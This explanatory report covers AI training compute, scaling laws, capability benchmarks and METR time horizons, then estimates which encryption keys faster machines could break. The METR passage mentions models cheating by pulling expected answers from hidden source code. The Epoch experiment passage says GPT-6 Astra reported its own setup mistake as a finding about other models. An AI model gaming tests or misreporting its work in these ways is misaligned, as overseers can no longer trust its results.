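| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain, because about 40% of its training cost comes from a rough estimate for a single model. These are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, the estimates would have to be far off for final runs to be the main use of R&D computing at any of the three companies.

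Developers also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final runs still took about a tenth of the R&D half, they would have used 5% of the total, or about 87,000 H100e at the end of the year. An equal split between training, experiments and inference would give training 570,000 H100e. The figures probably differ partly because "training" can include models that a company never releases.

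Several companies may also share a site, as at Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Fairwater Atlanta.

Hardware failures take up more time on larger machines. Suppose each chip and its supporting equipment causes one fault every five years, a figure chosen only for illustration. A run on 500,000 chips would then hit a fault about every five minutes. Developers save copies of the model as it trains, so they lose only the work since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. But the chips have to exchange results after every batch, so a fault in one chip can delay all the others. If each fault stopped the run for a minute, the machine would lose about a sixth of its time.

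### The largest known runs

According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate of training compute in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch AI had previously listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By these two estimates, the record grew about 1.7× a year, far below the long-run trend. The largest data center grew almost fourfold between the two releases.

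The table shows how large a machine each run would have needed to finish in 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization. It compares this with the largest site about 100 days before the model's release.

| Model | Capacity needed (H100e) | Largest site (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 73,000 | 200,000 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 137,000 | 760,000 | 5.5 |

Both ratios are below the ten that Pilz and colleagues found, but they depend on a guessed duration and very rough compute estimates, so we can't tell from them whether the usual ratio has changed.

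Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates of training compute can be off by as much as a factor of 30. Developers have not published the training compute of any of the leading models on her timeline, and almost none from the past year has even an outside estimate. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The largest training run to date could therefore have used well over 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

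When a model's training compute is unpublished, researchers usually estimate it from the number of chips and hours used, or by counting the operations needed to update the model's parameters. Epoch AI has also used benchmark scores to look for models that might have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Scores become a less reliable guide to compute as training methods improve, because a new model can match an old one's score with less compute.

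*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. According to the release, as quoted by backslashN, Anthropic's leading models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and many used considerably less.

That is surprisingly little, given that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about 30 hours at 8 bits and 40% utilization. So the size of Anthropic's machines can't have limited the final run for most of these models.

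Nesov points out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026. The more powerful Claude Mythos and Fable could therefore have used more compute. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 8 bits. If the statement covers those models, his guess was at least three times too high. He also cut his guess for a large pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP at 8 bits to 1.5 × 10^27 at 16 bits.

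Developers may also limit runs deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and that they not cross those limits until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Such limits would restrict the results of training rather than its FLOP, but they could still lead a machine's owner to do smaller runs than the machine allows.

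Even less is known about how compute divides between pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, because companies rarely disclose it, as Denain and Wu note. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how companies allocate compute and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of R&D compute in one week of July, and AI-driven R&D took about 12%. Neither category separates pretraining from reinforcement learning.

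### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the size of the training runs behind it by multiplying the world's AI computing by the leading company's share, and then by the share of that company's computing used for training.

For a run from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean expected a world total of 18 million H100e. The leading company would have 9% of this and use 40% of its share, about 650,000 H100e, for training. At a 16-bit speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e and 30% utilization, eight months of training gives the forecast of 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

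The table compares several of the forecasts with later estimates. The OpenAI average assumes steady exponential growth between Epoch AI's estimates of 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.743 million a year later.

| | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million H100e |
| Leading company's average computing in 2025 | 1 million H100e | about 0.9 million H100e (OpenAI) |
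| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | about $50 billion (OpenAI's commitment) |
| Largest run finished by May 2025 | 1 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, July 2025) |
| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Dean was close on computing but too low on spending. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is also high, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

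However, the runs seem to have been much smaller than Dean expected. Unless a developer has kept a larger run secret, the forecast for February 2026 was more than four times too high, even compared with a model released seven months later. The most likely cause is the 40% share assumed for training, since Denain and Wu's results suggest that final runs get much less. Dean described the forecasts of computing supply as informed but the division of compute within a company as a best guess, which fits how they turned out.

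Dean also guessed how training compute would be divided between stages. He expected post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, to grow from 40% of the leading company's training compute in 2024 to 60% in 2026 and 95% in late 2027. Published data isn't yet enough to confirm or refute this.

Dean's next run is due to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2027. Colossus 2, at its late-November size, would need about 200 days to perform that much computation at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, even with no other users. A developer could finish by March only by combining several sites or continuing a run already well under way.

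Epoch AI made a similarly high projection in November 2025. It wrote that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100e in two years if runs kept growing on trend. In 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, that many chips could do 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 18 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. To reach that total by November 2027, the compute used in the largest known run would have to grow about 12× a year.

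### What this means for 2030

If the largest run in 2030 still needed only a tenth of the largest machine's speed, a 100-day run at 16 bits would use about 7 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 7 × 10^28. Growth of 1.7× a year from GPT-6 Astra would also bring the largest run to about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in June 2030. At the older rate of 4.2× a year, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take the whole projected machine almost five months even at 8 bits. A single company could do a run that large, but only by giving one model a much bigger share of its computing than developers seem to now, or by training across several sites.

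## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute is quite a good predictor of how accurately a model predicts text, a weaker predictor of its test scores, and a poor predictor of its usefulness at real work. A forecast of what a bigger machine will achieve depends on all three relationships. It also has to allow for better training methods and for the compute a model uses when it runs, neither of which depends on the size of the training run.

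### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how bad its predictions are, so a lower loss is better. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average the results over the whole text.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan (now at Anthropic) and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula that became standard, the Chinchilla law:

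L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from many smaller training runs.

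Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed compute budget C, a bigger model has to train on less data. The loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. If developers keep that balance as C grows, A/N^a and B/D^b both shrink in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = ab/(a + b).

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the 2022 data and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which makes γ about 0.178. The table applies these values to Chinchilla, the DeepMind model the law is named after, and to a run with ten times the compute, split equally between model size and data.

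| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^a) | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^b) | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| Typical probability given to the right token | 13.9% | 14.6% |

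The tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss, the part above E, by a third, but it cuts the total loss by less than 3%. Each further tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. The typical probability is a geometric average, e^(−L), and by this formula no amount of compute would raise it above 16.2%.

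The previous section estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would use 7 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 7 to 74 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. With the same training methods, a run at the low end of that range would leave 70% of GPT-6 Astra's reducible loss, and a run at the high end would leave 46%.

### Revisions to the formula

Researchers have revised the advice on how to split training compute between model size and data several times. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects the published estimates. Under the 2020 results, a developer with ten times the compute should have made the model 5.4 times larger and used 1.9 times the data. Under the 2022 results, both should have grown about equally, by a little over three times. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the best split depended on the dataset. The 2026 paper also finds systematic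 errors in a common method of estimating the split, in which researchers train models of different sizes with the same compute and fit a parabola to their losses.

A more basic problem is that the Chinchilla law treats model size and data as independent. It implies that extra data lowers a small model's loss by exactly as much as a large model's. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together helps more than this. They added one constant, k:

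L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k is 1, the new law is the same as the Chinchilla law. Both were fitted to a set of small runs and then used to predict the loss of three larger ones, at about 10^22 FLOP. The Chinchilla law was off by 5.2% on average and the new law by 0.7%. On a second dataset the difference was much smaller, with errors of 2.5% for the Chinchilla law and 2.3% for the new law.

By Besiroglu's constants, a tenfold increase in compute at 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss by only about 5%, so the Chinchilla law's 5% error was about as large as that effect.

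*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found evidence that model size and data interact. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that general-purpose statistical methods fit it better than the Chinchilla formula. But this barely changed the forecast. The best of those methods gives γ = 0.16 instead of 0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute would leave 69% of the reducible loss instead of 66%.

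Limited data could matter more by 2030. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the amount of distinct data from the length of training, because a developer who runs out of new text has to repeat old text. It adds a term for overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data), which grows as the model gets larger and shrinks as the amount of distinct data increases.

Videau and colleagues used only runs below 10^23 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Companies presumably have private results from much larger runs. Based on the public evidence, larger runs seem likely to keep lowering the loss, but the size of the improvement at the 2030 scale is less certain than the neat formula makes it seem.

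### Better training methods

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching GPT-6 Astra in June 2030 would take about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute used to train the original. A developer could do that in 100 days with roughly 2,200 H100s, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization.

Forecasters often multiply physical compute by the efficiency gain from better training methods to get "effective compute". If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5× a year and methods become 3× more efficient a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. A forecast based only on machine size leaves out the improvement in methods.

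The size of that factor is disputed. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That rate is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gains had come from. Ho's rate implied a 22,000-fold improvement over the period. Gundlach's team retrained small models with individual innovations removed and found that the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold gain.

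Much of the missing improvement depended on scale. The switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps more as compute grows. When Gundlach and colleagues included such effects, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold at the largest scale, most of it from that switch.

If they are right, 3× a year is too high for small developers and may be about right only for the largest runs. Algorithmic progress also wouldn't be fully separate from compute. Some of that progress would have helped little without bigger machines, so it could slow too if machines grow more slowly. The estimate of 2,200 H100s is probably too low for the same reason.

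### From prediction error to test scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small change in it could come from better mathematics or from better guesses about punctuation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and steady progress on the steps of a task can look like a sudden jump in the score. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 0.9^20, or 12%, of such tasks. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%.

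Average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested forecasts for models with ten times more compute than the models used to make the forecasts. The average error was 6 percentage points for a large group of tasks combined and 18 points for individual tasks. An 18-point error is often large enough to leave it unclear whether a model can do a task reliably.

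Meta made a longer forecast that year for Llama 3.1 405B, spanning a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Its researchers used small models to predict how much probability the large one would give to the correct answers on a set of school science questions. They then converted this into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to earlier models. The predicted score was only slightly too low. But this is about the easiest case to forecast, because one company was using its own training recipe and the questions were multiple-choice.

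Compute is a much weaker guide across companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the ECI in October. Anthropic has said that most of its leading models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. If Opus 5.5 is one of them, it matched GPT-6 Astra with about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute.

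The single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Small gaps may not mean much, since Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 166, two points more than Lee does.

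Some of the underlying benchmarks are unreliable too. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

Forecasters also extrapolate the index over time instead of compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Claude Fable 5.2's November score of 174 as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

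### Compute spent on reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps or more attempts often give a better result. OpenAI's o1, an early example from 2024, averaged 74% on a difficult high school mathematics exam with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a second model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Training compute was the same in all three cases.

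These gains also diminish, with 64 times the compute adding nine points. But reasoning takes little compute compared with training. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would need 2 × 10^18 FLOP to write a million tokens. The compute that went into GPT-6 Astra could run such a model on about 470 million problems at a million tokens each. Someone with a large machine can therefore get better answers to a few important questions without training a new model, although doing the same for every user would take a lot of compute.

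A test score therefore depends partly on the budget allowed for reasoning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models and set their token budget so low that they couldn't return any answer in 22% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, when it was a mistake in the setup.

### From test scores to real work

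That experiment was part of a test of whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch AI's staff. The researchers gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the criteria.

The 65% score is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. The models may also be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, since the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. For example, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

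*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but rates it poor at software engineering. A model can therefore lead overall and still do badly in one field. The test is small and reflects one research organization's needs.

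Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest several reasons why benchmarks overstate usefulness. Designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmarks. Epoch AI's test understates usefulness in one respect. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the average leaves out work they have already partly handed over to AI.

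### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. The horizon isn't how long the model itself works, which is usually much shorter.

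METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon and s is how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

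An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day of anyone's job. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The professionals also start without the background knowledge an employee would have.

Recent models have become too good for METR's older set of tasks, which it considers unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66). For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it treated cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours (5 to 40), leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

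METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

Estimates of the growth rate have moved around too:

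| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3× |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10× |
| Since 2024, revised tasks (January 2026) | 89 days | 17× |
| Since 2023, as of October 2026 | 129 days (104–158) | 7× (5–11×) |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10× |

Measured time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The new tasks in the January revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper (METR 2026). METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days after the correction. It also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

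Even so, forecasters have tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative. A horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in November would be at the 80th percentile of her January forecast.

The November update also included work that needs judgment, and the models did much worse on it. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

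### Does training compute explain the growth?

Over the long run, time horizons and training compute grew at similar rates. Horizons grew 3.3× a year, and the compute used for the largest training runs grew 4.2× a year from 2018 to 2024. If the relationship is a power law, the horizon is proportional to compute to the power of ln 3.3 / ln 4.2, or about 0.83.

That relationship no longer holds. The largest known training run grew only 1.7× a year between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, which should have lengthened horizons by about 1.6× a year. Horizons have recently grown by an estimated 7× a year or more. Either developers have done much larger runs in secret or, more likely, most of the recent growth came from something other than the size of the training run. The obvious candidates are reinforcement learning, better methods and longer reasoning.

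The scaling law also suggests that growth in training compute alone doesn't explain why the length of task a model can complete, its horizon, has doubled every four months. If a model has a small chance of failing at each step, halving that chance roughly doubles its horizon. If the chance of failure fell in proportion to the reducible loss, each doubling of the horizon would take about 50 times the compute, and compute has not grown that much every four months. This calculation is crude, but it also shows why a model's abilities can keep improving at the same rate even as improvements in loss get smaller. Cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.5% raises the share of 100-step tasks a model completes from 37% to 61%.

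### Will scale keep paying?

The formula already includes diminishing returns in loss, so people who disagree about scale mostly disagree about what lower loss and more reinforcement learning will achieve. Hong, Burnham and Bye expect models to reach the standard of human work on one task after another, and expect the economic effects to become much larger as they do. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue, though he adds that they might not.

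Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was less impressed by scale. He had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, such as an eight-hour horizon by August, but several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and a large increase in reinforcement learning brought no very large jumps. The progress he had considered possible came about six months late, when Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

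Some of the recent speed may be temporary. While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, developers could increase it much faster than their total compute by moving chips from other work. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The evidence from METR and Epoch AI supports his view so far. More compute will probably bring larger and more predictable gains on work that a computer can check than on choosing a research question or judging an argument.

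## Which codes can a faster computer break?

A faster computer can break a code sooner, but some modern codes would resist even a machine billions of times faster than today's. How much extra speed helps depends on the best known method of attack. For several such methods, cryptographers know how much computation is needed well enough to estimate what a given machine could do. Stealing a key or exploiting flawed software is often easier than breaking the code.

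### Trying every key

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, is a symmetric cipher, meaning that the sender and receiver share one secret key that scrambles and unscrambles the message. Someone who intercepts a message can try keys one by one until readable text appears. A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. If the speed of the largest machine doubles every nine months, as it has for leading AI supercomputers, each doubling adds one bit to the length of key that can be searched in a given time.

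The machine projected for June 2030 has a peak speed of 2 × 10^22 operations a second. If testing a key takes 1,000 operations (an assumed figure), it could test 2 × 10^19 keys a second. Testing every 80-bit key would take about 17 hours, and testing every 128-bit key would take about 5 × 10^11 years. On average, finding the right key would take half as long.

Getting the 128-bit search down to one year would take 39 more doublings, or about 29 years at the same pace. Growth can't continue for that long, because the projection has power use doubling every year, and after 29 years the machine would need over 30 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

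The 2030 machine would also be slower at this job than its peak speed suggests. Testing a key mostly involves combining, shifting and looking up bits. The matrix circuits that give AI chips most of their speed are little use for that, so the general-purpose circuits have to do it. In an H100, these reach 66.9 trillion FLOP/s, but that figure counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. The chip can therefore do at most about 33 trillion bit operations a second, a thirtieth of its 16-bit peak. If the 2030 machine were slowed by the same factor, it would need about three weeks for the 80-bit search. A thirtyfold slowdown shortens the longest key it could search for in a given time by only about five bits.

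Chips designed for a single job do it much better than general-purpose chips. Bitcoin miners use such chips to calculate hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, and each hash takes very roughly as much work as testing a key. The Bitcoin network passed 10^21 hashes a second in 2025, 50 times the key-testing rate assumed for the 2030 machine. Bitcoin chips can't test AES keys, but the network's speed gives an idea of what a similar investment in key-testing chips could do.

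| Key length | Time at 2 × 10^19 keys a second (2030 machine) | Time at 10^21 keys a second (Bitcoin's rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 4 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 80 bits | 17 hours | 20 minutes |
| 96 bits | 125 years | 2.5 years |
| 112 bits | 8 million years | 160,000 years |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10^11 years | 1 × 10^10 years |

So 80-bit keys are already unsafe against an attacker with enough money, but this method is still far from able to break 128-bit keys, the shortest that AES allows.

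### Factoring large numbers

RSA, a widely used public-key system, is weaker than a symmetric cipher with a key of the same length because attackers can use a mathematical shortcut. In a public-key system, anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt or sign. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key.

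The best methods for factoring N look for two square numbers that differ by a multiple of N. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13.

For a number with hundreds of digits, it is hopeless to look for suitable squares directly. The number field sieve, the fastest known general method on ordinary computers, builds them from smaller pieces. It first searches for an enormous collection of numbers that split entirely into small primes, a step known as sieving. It then solves a huge system of linear equations to choose a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times, because the product of such a combination is a perfect square. The work grows roughly in proportion to

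exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The work of factoring an RSA key grows much more slowly with key length than the work of trying every key of a symmetric cipher. One extra bit doubles the work of breaking a symmetric cipher, but an RSA key of around 1,000 bits needs roughly 30 extra bits to double it. RSA keys therefore have to be much longer than symmetric keys to be equally strong. *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit RSA key as equal in strength to a 74-bit symmetric key.

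### The factoring records

In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers to test how hard factoring is. The number in each name is sometimes the length in decimal digits, as in RSA-260, and sometimes the length in bits, as in RSA-896.

| Number | Length | Factored | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | probably about 13.5 GPU-years |
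| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

A core-year is one processor core working for a year, and a GPU-year is the same for a graphics processor, the kind of chip most AI developers use. According to the announcement quoted in *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), sieving took 2,450 of the 2,700 core-years and solving the equations took the rest. The work used tens of thousands of machines for a few months.

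Eric Lu, who factored RSA-260, gave few details at first. Sixteen days after that record, Weis set the next one by factoring RSA-896 with Anthropic's Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors, which anyone can check by multiplying. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the run took ten days, which implies about 1,100 GPUs. The GPUs were idle at the time, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Renting them at $2 per GPU-hour would have cost about $530,000.

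RSA-896 is 6.7 times as hard to factor as RSA-250 by the formula, so factoring it would have taken about 18,000 core-years on the older processors. Each GPU therefore did the work of roughly 600 of those cores. The 2026 records came from better use of hardware, not from a new way to factor.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what longer keys would cost with the same software and GPUs.

| RSA key | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years |
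|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 times | 1 × 10^12 |
| 3,072 bits | 1.3 × 10^17 times | 4 × 10^18 |

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, gives the same ratio for 2,048 bits. All of these figures are probably too low, because they ignore the extra memory that larger numbers need. Solving the equations is also harder to divide among many machines than the sieving is.

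Even so, at $2 per GPU-hour, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost about $16 million, which many governments and companies could afford. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging 1,024-bit signatures and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

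Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA key, though people have long expected it. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) called 1,024-bit keys the next hurdle after researchers factored a 307-digit number, which is nearly as long. But that number's special form made it much easier to factor than an RSA key.

The machine projected for 2030 would need about 50,000 years to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, the usual minimum today. This assumes that the machine has the peak speed of about 20 million H100s and that the GPUs that factored RSA-896 were about as fast as H100s. Cutting the time to one year would take 16 more doublings in speed, or 12 years of growth at the recent pace. By then the machine would use about nine times as much electricity as the world does now.

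### Forecasting how long keys should be

Data can stay sensitive for decades, so people who choose key lengths have to forecast the computers of the future. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul did this for every year up to 2050. They started with DES, an older US standard with a 56-bit key, and assumed that it gave adequate protection until 1982. They also assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. The first assumption adds two-thirds of a bit a year and the second adds a tenth, so the symmetric key length needed in year *y* is

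56 + 0.767 × (*y* − 1982)

This comes to 70 bits in 2000, 90 bits in 2026 and 128 bits around 2076.

The hardware part of the forecast has held up well. Its extra 0.767 bits a year assumes that attackers' computing power grows 1.70× a year, matching the average growth of the top TOP500 score since 1993. AI supercomputers have grown faster, at 2.5× a year, but they are newer and are poor at searching keys.

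For RSA, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that better methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months. On that basis, 1,024-bit keys stopped being adequate around 2002 and 2,048-bit keys around 2023. The table compares their model with the dates on which researchers factored numbers of various lengths.

| Length | Last year of adequate protection in the model | Publicly factored | Gap |
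|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1985 | 1999 | 14 years |
| 768 bits | 1994 | 2009 | 15 years |
| 829 bits | 1996 | 2020 | 24 years |
| 896 bits | 1998 | 2026 | 28 years |

Some gap is natural, because Lenstra and Verheul had in mind attackers with much more money than academic researchers. But the gap has doubled since 1999, so the records have advanced about half as fast as the model.

Most of the error seems to come from the assumption about better methods. Under the model, factoring RSA-250 in 2020 would take about 23,000 MIPS-years (a MIPS-year is a year's work at a million instructions a second). That is two or three core-years, since a modern core does very roughly 10 billion instructions a second. The real computation took 2,700 core-years, about a thousand times as much.

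This mistake was fairly harmless, since it led people to use longer keys than they needed, which require little extra computation. An error in the other direction would have led to keys that were too short and exposed secrets. Factoring records help correct such forecasts. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers who factored RSA-250, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are necessary for updating key size recommendations.

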